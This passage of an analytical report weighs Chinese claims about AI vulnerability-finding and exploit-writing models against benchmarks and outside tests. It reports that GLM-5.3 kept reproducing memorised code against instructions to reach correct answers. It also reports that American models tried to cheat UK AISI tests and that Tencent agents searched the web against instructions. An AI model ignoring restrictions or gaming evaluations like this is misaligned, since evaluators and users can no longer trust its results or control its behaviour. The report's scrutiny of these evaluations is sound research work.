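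Zhou conceded that Chinese models still had a gap of 20% to 30% in basic ability, but argued that 360 could make up the gap by combining weaker models with its own security data and procedures. The concession deserves less trust than a company's admission of weakness usually would, because it also helps 360 sell its product. Zhou likened the American approach to training a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

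*Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that such a weapon "cannot be held solely in the hands of others". Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so American organisations could search Chinese software for flaws with a tool that Chinese defenders had never seen. Zhou wanted a domestic equivalent to give China "reciprocal" deterrence, like that between nuclear powers.

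Deterrence works only if the other side believes in the weapon, which gives Zhou a reason to exaggerate. Zhou also sells security software and sits on China's top political advisory body. None of this disproves the claim that 360 has caught up. The complaint about unequal access was accurate whether or not Tulongfeng worked well.

News reports differed in how strongly they presented 360's claims. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) kept to the company's main claim. The headline in VUB's *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it's built an AI bug-finder* (2026) called the system "better than" Mythos. In the CBINEWS headline, Zhou also claimed to surpass Mythos, but in the article he claimed to equal it at finding flaws and surpass it only in certain respects.

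### How CyberGym works

Z.ai and China Mobile both reported scores on the CyberGym benchmark, so their claims are easier to examine. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's continuous fuzzing service had found all of them, and the projects' maintainers had fixed them. The benchmark takes 1,368 of the flaws from an existing collection and adds 139 newer ones.

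In the standard version, each task begins with the program's source code from just before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a description of the flaw. Half of the descriptions have 24 words or fewer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write them by rewording programmers' notes on each fix, and dropped flaws whose notes did not give the cause and approximate location. For the photo viewer in the earlier example, the description might be that the code for reading a certain image format fails to check the size written in the file.

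The model has to produce an input, such as a malformed photo, that triggers this flaw. It can run the program, check for a crash, and revise the input. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

The scorer then opens the photo in the old and repaired versions of the program. Both versions have extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if only the old version crashes. If both crash, the photo has probably triggered a different flaw, or the repair was incomplete. The model doesn't have to turn the crash into an exploit or write a fix.

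CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much help the model gets:

| Level | What the model receives besides the old code |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The description |
| 2 | The description and a record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | All of this, plus the fix and the repaired code |

The public leaderboard uses level 1. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws at level 1 but 3.5% at level 0.

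The description helps so much because it confirms that there is a flaw and gives its type and rough location. Half of the programs in CyberGym have more than 387,000 lines of code. Without a description, a model might spend days searching a part of the program that has no flaws, with nothing to indicate when it should stop.

Someone also has to sort through the crashes when looking for new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* drew attention to a side result in the CyberGym paper. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the models produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired programs. Manual checks of these led to nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. At level 1 the scorer does this sorting automatically because it has the repaired version of the program, which doesn't exist for a new flaw.

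Reproducing known flaws and finding new ones are still related skills. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects without descriptions of any flaws, and confirmed 7 new flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known flaws. The researchers concluded that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but two models are weak evidence for that.

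CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Memory errors are a large share of serious flaws, but a bank also has to worry about faulty login checks and weak cryptography.

Memorisation has become harder to rule out since 2025. The researchers compared four models' scores on flaws that became public before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no significant difference. But the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, so the comparison can't be repeated for models with later cutoffs, which may have seen every flaw in training.

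### GLM-5.3's lead of eleven tasks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with Chinese and American rivals on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitGym has 869 tasks and, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build exploits.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5, with fallback | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
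| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Sources disagree about the name of the Anthropic model. The card lists it as Fable 5 "w/ fallback", but *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity* (Jessie, 2026) attributes the 78% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5, and other accounts attribute the 83.8% on CyberGym to Mythos 5 as well. "Fallback" presumably means that another model takes over when Fable 5 refuses a task, as it did on every attack task in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. If so, the score is for a combination of models.

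GLM-5.3 leads this entry on CyberGym by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks out of 1,507. Each model would probably get a slightly different score if it ran the benchmark again or faced another 1,507 flaws of the same kind. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.845\times 0.155}{1507}}\approx 0.0093.$$

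The standard error is about 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and almost the same for its rival. The standard error of the difference is larger, about 1.3 points, because both scores are uncertain. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 0.7 points would appear about 60% of the time, so the lead is no evidence that GLM-5.3 is better.

A more precise comparison is possible because both models attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both solved, or both failed, cancel out. Suppose that only one of the two models solved each of $m$ tasks. Between equally good models, chance alone would typically produce a lead of about $\sqrt{m}$ tasks, so a lead of 11 is convincing only if

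$$11>1.96\sqrt{m},\quad\text{or}\quad m<32.$$

Each model failed more than 230 tasks, so the models would have to fail almost exactly the same ones. This could happen if most of the remaining tasks are faulty. Failures overlapped far less in the CyberGym paper, where the best model solved 17.9% of the tasks and all the models together solved 27.2%. Z.ai could settle the matter by publishing the result for each task.

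Differences in how testers run the benchmark can also be larger than the lead. GPT-4.1 scores 11.6% on the UK AI Security Institute's *CyberGym*, a public version of the test, and 9.4% in the original paper. Jessie noted that Z.ai's own Chinese documentation puts GLM-5.3 at 83.5%, which would place it behind the American entry. Z.ai gave its model unlimited time for each task, but it ran the benchmark only once, removed the projects' version histories, which could give away the answers, and restricted internet access to a short list of sites.

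The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that GLM-5.3 is about as good as the best American models at reproducing flaws that someone has described. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. GLM-5.3 reached the same level four months later, at the short end of UK AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months. Another Chinese company's model, DeepSeek's latest V4 Pro, scored 83.3% in Z.ai's table.

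### Further behind on exploits

American models lead on the other two benchmarks by margins too large for sampling error to explain. On ExploitBench, the Anthropic entry is 23.6 points ahead of GLM-5.3. In the six-hour ExploitGym test, the Anthropic entry solved 247 tasks (28%), GLM-5.3 solved 130 (15%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%.

The gap on ExploitGym also grew when the models had more time. When the time limit rose from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 24% more tasks and the two American entries each solved about 36% more. UK AISI had found a similar pattern in its cyber ranges, where earlier Chinese models were further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

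Z.ai adjusted those hours for how fast each model writes, crediting GLM-5.3 with 115 tokens per second and Kimi K3 with 40. In six hours of non-stop writing, GLM-5.3 would produce about 2.5 million tokens and Kimi K3 under 900,000. Part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 may therefore come from speed, which helps someone in a hurry but doesn't make the model better at the work. The card describes this method only for the Chinese models, so the American results may come from tests with different settings.

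Still, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym. Both use the same base model, so the gains came entirely from later training. The card calls the cyber skills "emergent" and says that they developed faster than expected. But as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, Z.ai had specifically trained the model by having it practise finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai therefore set out to build this ability, though it may well have underestimated how much the practice would help.

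Z.ai's table is more believable because it includes two unfavourable comparisons alongside the favourable one. Its 32.2% score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench also matches the figure from the British and American government testers.

The Axios headline described the model as "nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI". That is fair for CyberGym but misleading for ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 solved about half as many tasks as one American entry and fewer than half as many as the other. The article added that GLM-5.3 "trailed only" the two American models on ExploitBench, which is true but omits that it was more than 20 points behind second place. eWeek's headline, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, did attribute the claim to Z.ai.

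Z.ai itself also overstated the result. Its card calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art on CyberGym for vulnerability discovery". The standard CyberGym task is to reproduce a flaw from a description, so the score does not measure discovery. GLM-5.3 also had the best score only among the individual models in Z.ai's table. A specialised security system had posted 93.2% on August 8, six days before Z.ai's announcement.

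### Z.ai's disclosure record and its "open shield"

Alongside the scores, Z.ai opened a site listing vulnerabilities that it said its models had found. It claimed 2,436 across 269 projects. Accounts differ on how severe they were. Axios counted more than 1,000 as "critical and high", without separating the two. The affected software included the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, and widely used VMware and Apache projects.

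Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws is more direct evidence of an ability to discover flaws than a CyberGym score, because nobody gave the models a description of them. Where Z.ai names the affected project, its claim is also easier to check than 360's total, since the maintainers can say whether they received a report and whether the flaw was real. Until they do, the count is unconfirmed. Z.ai also credited the discoveries to its GLM models in general, so the count can't show how good GLM-5.3 is at finding flaws.

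Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

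The company justified releasing the weights by arguing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and must also have an "open shield". On this argument, attackers can already study open-source code, so its maintainers should have a strong tool that no foreign company can withhold from them. Axios gave a supporting example, reporting that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping.

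The objection to releasing the weights is that attackers get the same tool as defenders. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, so a user could remove the safeguards it had spent two weeks improving. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

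Two weeks also gave defenders only a short head start. Wang and colleagues followed the standard practice of giving maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A volunteer who maintains a small project might receive nine reports from Z.ai and still be working through them when the weights come out.

The delay is weak evidence of strength, because Z.ai lost little by waiting. Publishing the weights is much stronger evidence, because outsiders can now check the scores. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in one month.

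### China Mobile's TieYing and systems of several agents

In November the state-run Qianjiang Evening News reported that China Mobile's system, TieYing, scored 96.35% on CyberGym, equivalent to 1,452 of the 1,507 tasks. ChinaTechNews' *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score on a Brutal Global Cybersecurity* (2026) relayed the claim that this ranked first in the world among telecoms operators and state-owned companies.

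TieYing ranked first only within a narrow category. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026) had already reported 97% in August, so TieYing's score was not the highest on the benchmark, although sampling error could explain the difference. A reader who noticed only "ranked first" and "96.35%" would probably not realise this.

TieYing's score of 96.35%, compared with 83.1% for Mythos, does not show that China Mobile has the better model, because TieYing is a system of several AI agents. One agent splits each job into parts and assigns them to others, which work in parallel. Five specialised modules examine the code in different ways and check one another's findings, and a shared memory keeps useful leads and drops dead ends.

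Tencent's results with a similar system show how much this can add. Tencent (2026) built its Xuanwu Atuin AI around Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with procedures written by human experts and a manager agent that assigns work to specialists. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports a repeat of the test with GLM-5.2. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS built its own system on GLM-5.3. The table compares both companies' scores with Z.ai's figures for the same models in a general-purpose harness.

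| Underlying model | General-purpose harness | Specialised system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | 84.0% (Tencent) | 15.3 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 84.8% (Tencent) | 7.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 95.0% (NSFOCUS) | 10.5 points |

GLM-5.1 running in Tencent's system scored about as high as Z.ai's much newer GLM-5.3 did without one. When Tencent replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2, the system's score rose by only 0.8 points, even though GLM-5.2 scores 8.5 points higher than GLM-5.1 in the general-purpose harness. The system apparently made up for most of the older model's weaknesses. A system's high score can therefore be weak evidence of the model's ability. ChinaTechNews' account of TieYing doesn't name the model, so the 96.35% can't show how much Chinese models have improved.

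The CyberGym leaderboard provides only some of the information needed for a fair comparison. Under the rules on the site, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, each entry lists the system, the model and the number of trials, and a task counts as solved if any trial succeeds. But in a single Tencent trial, several agents could draft and test multiple inputs, and a reviewer could send them back for revision. Two entries with one trial each may therefore have used very different amounts of computing.

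Tencent's results also show how easily a score can be wrong without any intent to cheat. Its first result was 85.1%. After talking to the CyberGym team, Tencent found that its system had used feedback from the repaired version of the program, which the rules did not allow. It ran the test again without that feedback and got 84.0%. Tencent had not blocked internet access, so it also had to redo 127 runs in which agents had looked things up against instructions. An AI reviewer flagged these runs, and staff checked 50 of the runs it had passed. Tencent deserves credit for publishing all this, and a company that checked less carefully might have reported a higher score.

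TieYing's score of 96.35% leaves only 55 tasks unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. depthfirst, a security company that also develops its own tests, found that some failures were caused by the harness or by descriptions that did not match the fix. It argued that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. If so, systems like TieYing need a harder test, such as the Berkeley group's *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which requires a system to find a flaw without a description, prove it and repair it. The test has 920 tasks from 139 projects, according to depthfirst.

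China Mobile says it will next use TieYing to check its own code, inspect new services before launch and look for old flaws in its network.

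## Four outside tests of GLM-5.3

Outsiders can do little to check China Mobile's 96.35%, but anyone with enough hardware can test GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published the model's weights at the end of August 2026. By the end of October four organisations had reported results: CAISI, Anthropic, the testing lab Irregular, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. None needed Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not cut off a tester whose results it disliked.

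Publishing the weights also put Z.ai's reputation with investors at risk, because outsiders could test the model. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, at a market value of $7 billion. If outside tests had shown that Z.ai invented its scores, its investors would soon have heard. That makes its table of scores a more credible signal than a percentage published on its own, but only for the numbers that someone checks.

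### Level with Mythos Preview, behind the newest models

CAISI published its assessment on September 17. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that CAISI scored the model at about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's V8 engine.

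In July, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2% on the same benchmark. If CAISI kept its method, GLM-5.3 nearly tripled its predecessor's score and slightly beat Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, four months and a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and that gap fits the estimated lag.

This partly answers a question UK AISI left open in the summer about whether Chinese companies would need longer than usual to repeat the jump that American models made in April. On ExploitBench, Z.ai repeated it in about four months. American models had improved further by then, and in August the leading ones averaged 76.2%, about 15 points above CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3.

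CAISI's score was higher than Z.ai's own, which was 54.4%, or 8.70 out of 16. A reader who distrusts CAISI might have expected it to mark a Chinese model down, but a high score can also suit American officials, since it helps them present Chinese models as a danger. Any bias in CAISI's score is hard to correct for because it could have raised or lowered the result.

Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai for customers, published its own tests on September 29. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. If each model made $n$ independent attempts, a gap of two points would stand out from chance only when

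$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88+0.14\times 0.86}{n}}<0.02,$$

which requires about 2,200 attempts per model. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the real number would be higher. Unless Anthropic ran a very large test, the two models did about equally well.

GLM-5.3 had compared less well in Z.ai's own table. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, it solved 15% of the tasks in six hours, while Anthropic's model solved 28%. Much of the difference between the two companies' comparisons probably comes from which Anthropic model they used. Z.ai chose one of Anthropic's newer products, while Anthropic apparently used the model it had announced in April.

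Anthropic's result went against its commercial interest by showing that a free rival had nearly caught up with a product it sells to a select few, but Anthropic also had something to gain. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote up the tests, credited the restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving trusted defenders a head start, during which those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Evidence that GLM-5.3 is highly capable makes that restriction look wiser and strengthens the case against publishing weights at all. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were weak, though they acknowledged that its abilities could help defenders as well.

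### Attacks with many steps

A model that can build an exploit may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, described how Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks with CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 scenarios in simulated networks that drew on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

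"At least once" is a generous standard, so the three completed scenarios show what GLM-5.3 can do, but not how reliably it does it.

AsiaOne compared this result with GPT-6 Astra's, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment. If each set of scenarios is a random sample of the attacks that someone might attempt, the Wilson method, also used for UK AISI's results, gives a range for the true success rate of 8% to 50% for three of 13 and 60% to 98% for nine of ten. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-6 Astra is very probably the better attacker unless its ten scenarios were much easier.

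Irregular's results suggest that the lag may also be longer than CAISI's four months. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 is about eight months behind on this kind of task if it is only at the start of that progression, and less if it is further along. A longer lag on long attacks would match UK AISI's results for earlier Chinese models.

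GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, so refusals did not lower its score. They had lowered the scores of several American models in other tests. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.3's safeguards, however. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August that these included training the model to reject malicious tasks, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. Irregular used the official released weights. Screening and monitoring normally run on a company's own servers and aren't included in a download, so only the training would have applied, and it evidently did not stop the model in these scenarios.

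Irregular advised organisations to test how well such models follow restrictions before giving them more freedom. The advice is sensible, though this kind of testing is Irregular's business.

### How much the model remembered

Irregular also examined whether GLM-5.3 relies on remembered code to find flaws, a problem that most testers worry about but don't investigate. It added flaws to open-source programs and had the model look for them. Its researchers, with help from an AI agent, then read transcripts of the successful runs. In roughly 80% of the runs they examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result.

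In the photo viewer example, the original program has a line that checks the size written in the photo file, and the tester deletes that line. A model that has seen the original many times in training may detect that a line is missing without working out what it protected against, and it would still get full marks for discovery. On a program it had never seen, the same model would have to work out what the code does with the size.

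Planting new flaws, as DARPA's organisers did in the AI Cyber Challenge, only partly protects a test against memorisation, because a model can still recall the code as it was before the flaws were added. Nobody has measured how much such recall helped the systems in DARPA's final, which used older models. The same weakness would affect any test that plants flaws in well-known public code.

Pogorelec reported that the remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. The share of successful runs that would have failed without that code could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 80%. To narrow that range, Irregular could run the same test on private code, or on public code it had rewritten to look unfamiliar but work the same way.

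The 80% figure itself may also be inaccurate. The reviewers could spot remembered code only if the model wrote it down, so they may have missed runs in which the model relied on memory without showing it. They could also have mistaken a good guess for a memory, because much code is conventional enough for a competent programmer to predict.

This kind of memory would help a defender check whether someone had tampered with their copy of a popular open-source library, but it would be useless on a bank's own payment software, which the model has never seen. Scores from tests on public code therefore probably overstate how well the model would do on private code.

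GLM-5.3 broke no rules by using remembered code in that test. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets the desired result by ignoring a restriction. Pogorelec's headline about the model cheating to reach correct answers fits these separate tests but not the ones behind the 80%.

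These problems are not limited to Chinese models. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code, and UK AISI had caught all five of the American models it examined trying to cheat. A model can still use memorised answers when its internet access is cut off, as Z.ai largely did for its own tests.

### The run that scored 0.61

Japan AISI had less at stake than the other testers because none of the models it compared was Japanese. In an earlier evaluation, published on October 2, GLM-5.2 scored 2.80 out of 16 on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. Japan AISI concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That conclusion was out of date almost immediately, because GLM-5.3 was already available and others were reporting that it was much stronger. Japan AISI repeated the test with it and published the results on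 October 30.

日本時事新聞 reports that the model made one attempt at each of the 41 flaws, with a limit of 300 exchanges between the model and the harness. To earn points, it had to submit its exploit by calling a scoring tool, which ran the code and recorded what the exploit achieved.

GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, far below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It earned points on only nine flaws, compared with 37 for GLM-5.2. If this result had been published as it stood, it would have suggested that Z.ai had made up its numbers.

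Japan AISI went through the logs instead. On 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool, so it scored zero regardless of what it had built. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges, although GLM-5.3 is supposed to work through a problem in text before it acts.

This suggested that the problem lay in the harness. A model's only memory of earlier exchanges is the text that the harness sends back to it. If the harness drops the reasoning, the model can see what it did earlier but not why, or what it planned to do next. This is a severe handicap on a task with up to 300 exchanges. Japan AISI changed three settings at once: whether the harness sent earlier reasoning back to the model, whether it kept the reasoning it received in the running record, and whether it explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then called the scoring tool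 181 times instead of 19, and no flaw went unscored.

| Model | Score at first (of 16) | Score after the changes | Flaws where it at least gained access to memory inside the sandbox | Flaws where it took control of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | not retested | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

The last two columns use the later scores for the GLM models. GLM-5.3 exploited seven of the eight top-tier flaws to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight rival in July, had not done so with any of them.

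The missing submissions account for only part of the shortfall. An average score of 0.61 across 41 flaws comes to 25 points, all from nine flaws, or about 2.8 points each. Submissions of the same quality for all 41 would have averaged about 2.8, still far below 8.34. So the faulty settings apparently also made the exploits worse. One likely reason is that GLM-5.3 called the scoring tool only about twice for each of those nine flaws, compared with more than four times per flaw in the later run. Each call shows the model how far its exploit got, which helps it improve the next version.

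GLM-5.2 gained only 0.57 points from the same changes. Settings that hardly mattered for one model had greatly lowered its successor's score, so testers cannot assume that a harness that worked for one version will work for the next. Japan AISI could not say which of the three settings was responsible, because it had changed them together. Testing each change separately would have been more informative, but slower and more expensive. The later GLM-5.3 run alone took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679.

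The mistake was easy to notice because the result was absurd. If the settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only two points, to about 6.3, the result would have looked reasonable. A tester could have published it in good faith, and readers could have taken it as evidence that Z.ai had exaggerated.

If testers keep adjusting a harness until their score agrees with the developer's, they will tend to confirm whatever the developer published. That seems a minor concern here, because the logs showed a specific fault and Japan AISI reported only one round of changes. The corrected score for GLM-5.2, 21.0%, is also close to the 21.4% that CAISI measured in July.

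The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable, because Japan AISI did not retest it. CAISI had run that model without its external filters and scored it at 38.1%, or about 6.1 points. That is higher than Japan AISI's 5.22 but well below GLM-5.3's 8.34.

The results for GLM-5.3 also show that token counts are a poor measure of cost. On the 40 flaws where Japan AISI could compare all three models, GLM-5.3 used the most tokens before first reaching the lowest tier, an average of 11.3 million. At the developers' prices this cost $3.70, about half of the $7.26 for Opus 4.8. Giving both models the same token budget, rather than the same amount of money, would therefore shift the advantage from GLM-5.3 to Opus 4.8.

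Japan AISI warned against taking the eight top-tier results as eight ways into a real browser, because it ran the V8 engine without Chrome's other protections. The flaws were also old, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses or exploits for them. The scoring tool confirmed what each exploit did but not which flaw it used, so some exploits may have used a different flaw from the one in the task. Japan AISI added that a low score doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can choose their own tools and settings. This caution applies to Japan AISI's own score of 0.61.

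Japan AISI also proposed using the results to help security teams decide what to patch first. Teams already look at severity ratings, lists of flaws that attackers are using, and estimates of which flaws they will use next, but none of these shows what a particular AI model can do with a flaw. The proposal, called AI-MEVIS, would add that information. Japan AISI said it had not tested whether this would improve anyone's decisions.

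### One attempt or the best of three

GLM-5.3 has three ExploitBench scores: 8.34 from Japan AISI, 8.70 from Z.ai and about 9.8 from CAISI. The testers used different counting methods. Japan AISI gave the model one attempt at each flaw, while CAISI gave it three and kept the best.

If a model earns 5, 8 and 11 points on three attempts at one flaw, its average is 8 but its best is 11. How much this adds to the overall score depends on how much the model's results vary from attempt to attempt. When the results follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of three is

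$$\mu+0.85\,\sigma.$$

With $\mu=8.34$, the formula gives 9.8 when $\sigma$ is about 1.7, so a typical variation of fewer than two milestones between attempts would explain the whole difference between the Japan AISI and CAISI scores. Real results don't follow an exact bell curve, and the harnesses differed, but the two scores are compatible.

Counts of complete successes are even more sensitive. GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing on seven of the 41 flaws in one attempt each. If it always succeeded on those seven and never on the others, three attempts would still give seven. At the other extreme, if every flaw had the same 7-in-41 chance on each attempt, three attempts would be expected to give

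$$41\left(1-\left(\tfrac{34}{41}\right)^3\right)\approx 18.$$

In the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the strongest models exploited an average of 20 flaws well enough to run their own code. A single-attempt count is not enough to tell whether GLM-5.3 is far behind that average or almost level with it.

Z.ai's 8.70 also seems to come from three attempts. Its description of the method is not entirely clear, but Z.ai appears to credit the model with every milestone it reached in any of them. This is slightly more generous than keeping the best run. If each of two runs reaches a milestone that the other misses, pooling the runs counts both milestones, while keeping the best run counts only one.

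By that reading, CAISI got a higher score from GLM-5.3 than Z.ai did, despite counting slightly more strictly. Japan AISI scored nearly as high with a third as many attempts. The harness probably explains the difference. Z.ai used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, while CAISI's harness for GLM-5.2 had included automatic messages telling a stalled model to continue. There is no sign that Z.ai inflated this score.

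### Which of Z.ai's numbers others reproduced

| Z.ai's figure | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| 54.4% on ExploitBench | Japan AISI: 52.1%, one attempt. CAISI: about 61%, best of three |
| 2.2 times GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench | Japan AISI: 2.5 times |
| 105 tasks solved on ExploitGym in two hours, 130 in six | No confirmed rerun |
| 84.5% on CyberGym | No known rerun of the model by itself |
| 2,436 flaws found in 269 projects | None from these tests |

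The ExploitBench result is the best supported. Testers for two governments got scores close to or above Z.ai's, and the improvement over GLM-5.2 appears however they count the attempts. The evidence on ExploitGym is weaker. Z.ai's two-hour score works out to 12%, the same as Anthropic's figure for working exploits, but AsiaOne doesn't name the tasks Anthropic used, so the match may be a coincidence.

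Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of CyberGym, the benchmark on which Z.ai claimed to be ahead of the American models. The closest result is NSFOCUS's 95.0%, but it can't be used to verify Z.ai's 84.5% because NSFOCUS's specialised system did part of the work.

Cost is probably not why outside testers left Z.ai's claim to first place on CyberGym unchecked. At the $16.57 per flaw that Japan AISI paid on ExploitBench, all 1,507 CyberGym tasks would cost about $25,000, and probably less, since the model only has to trigger a crash. More likely, testers no longer find the benchmark worth running, because the leading models all score within a couple of points of one another and first place means little.

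Even a rerun that scored exactly 84.5% would not show how much GLM-5.3 had memorised. Every CyberGym task uses public code that maintainers later fixed, so a model that has memorised the fixed version can compare it with the flawed one. GLM-5.3 seems to have done this with Irregular's planted flaws.

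## From test scores to working defences in government and industry

Benchmarks use staged targets or flaws that someone has already fixed. In 2026 the British government tried frontier models on the code behind its own services and published the results in June. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly, in-person sessions in which teams from nine government organisations searched the government's public code for unknown flaws. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department. Specialists from UK AISI also took part.

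### The British trial

The centre gave teams access to models and let them build their own tools. It did not list the models, but one department wrote five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, based on an audit of hundreds of services. Another team started with ordinary scanning programs. A model then read the source code around each warning, checked whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious one, and judged which findings held up. A third team used a chain of AI agents, each of which challenged the previous one's work. In one case an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place.

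People still made the decisions. On the team with the chain of agents, a staff member checked every line, confirmed that the weak code was exposed, and dealt with false alarms. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that careless searches left already stretched security teams to sort the results. It did not report how many hours the checking took or how many false alarms people threw out, both of which another government would need to know to plan its own trial.

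The teams ended up with 407 findings. The worst could have exposed data or let outsiders run their own commands on government systems. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were already known to departments, which had contained them in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", but the centre reported complete repair only for the critical ones.

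The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That leaves out the staff, who were probably the larger expense.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". One reason is that how teams organised the work mattered more than their choice of model, and many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Another is that every finding still had to go through a department's normal process for setting priorities, reviewing changes and releasing fixes.

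If the centre is right about the models, a country whose best model is four months behind loses little when it scans its own code. Tencent's CyberGym results also support this, since its specialised system nearly eliminated the difference in scores between two versions of GLM. But the centre published no comparison of different models on the same code, so its view is an informed judgement.

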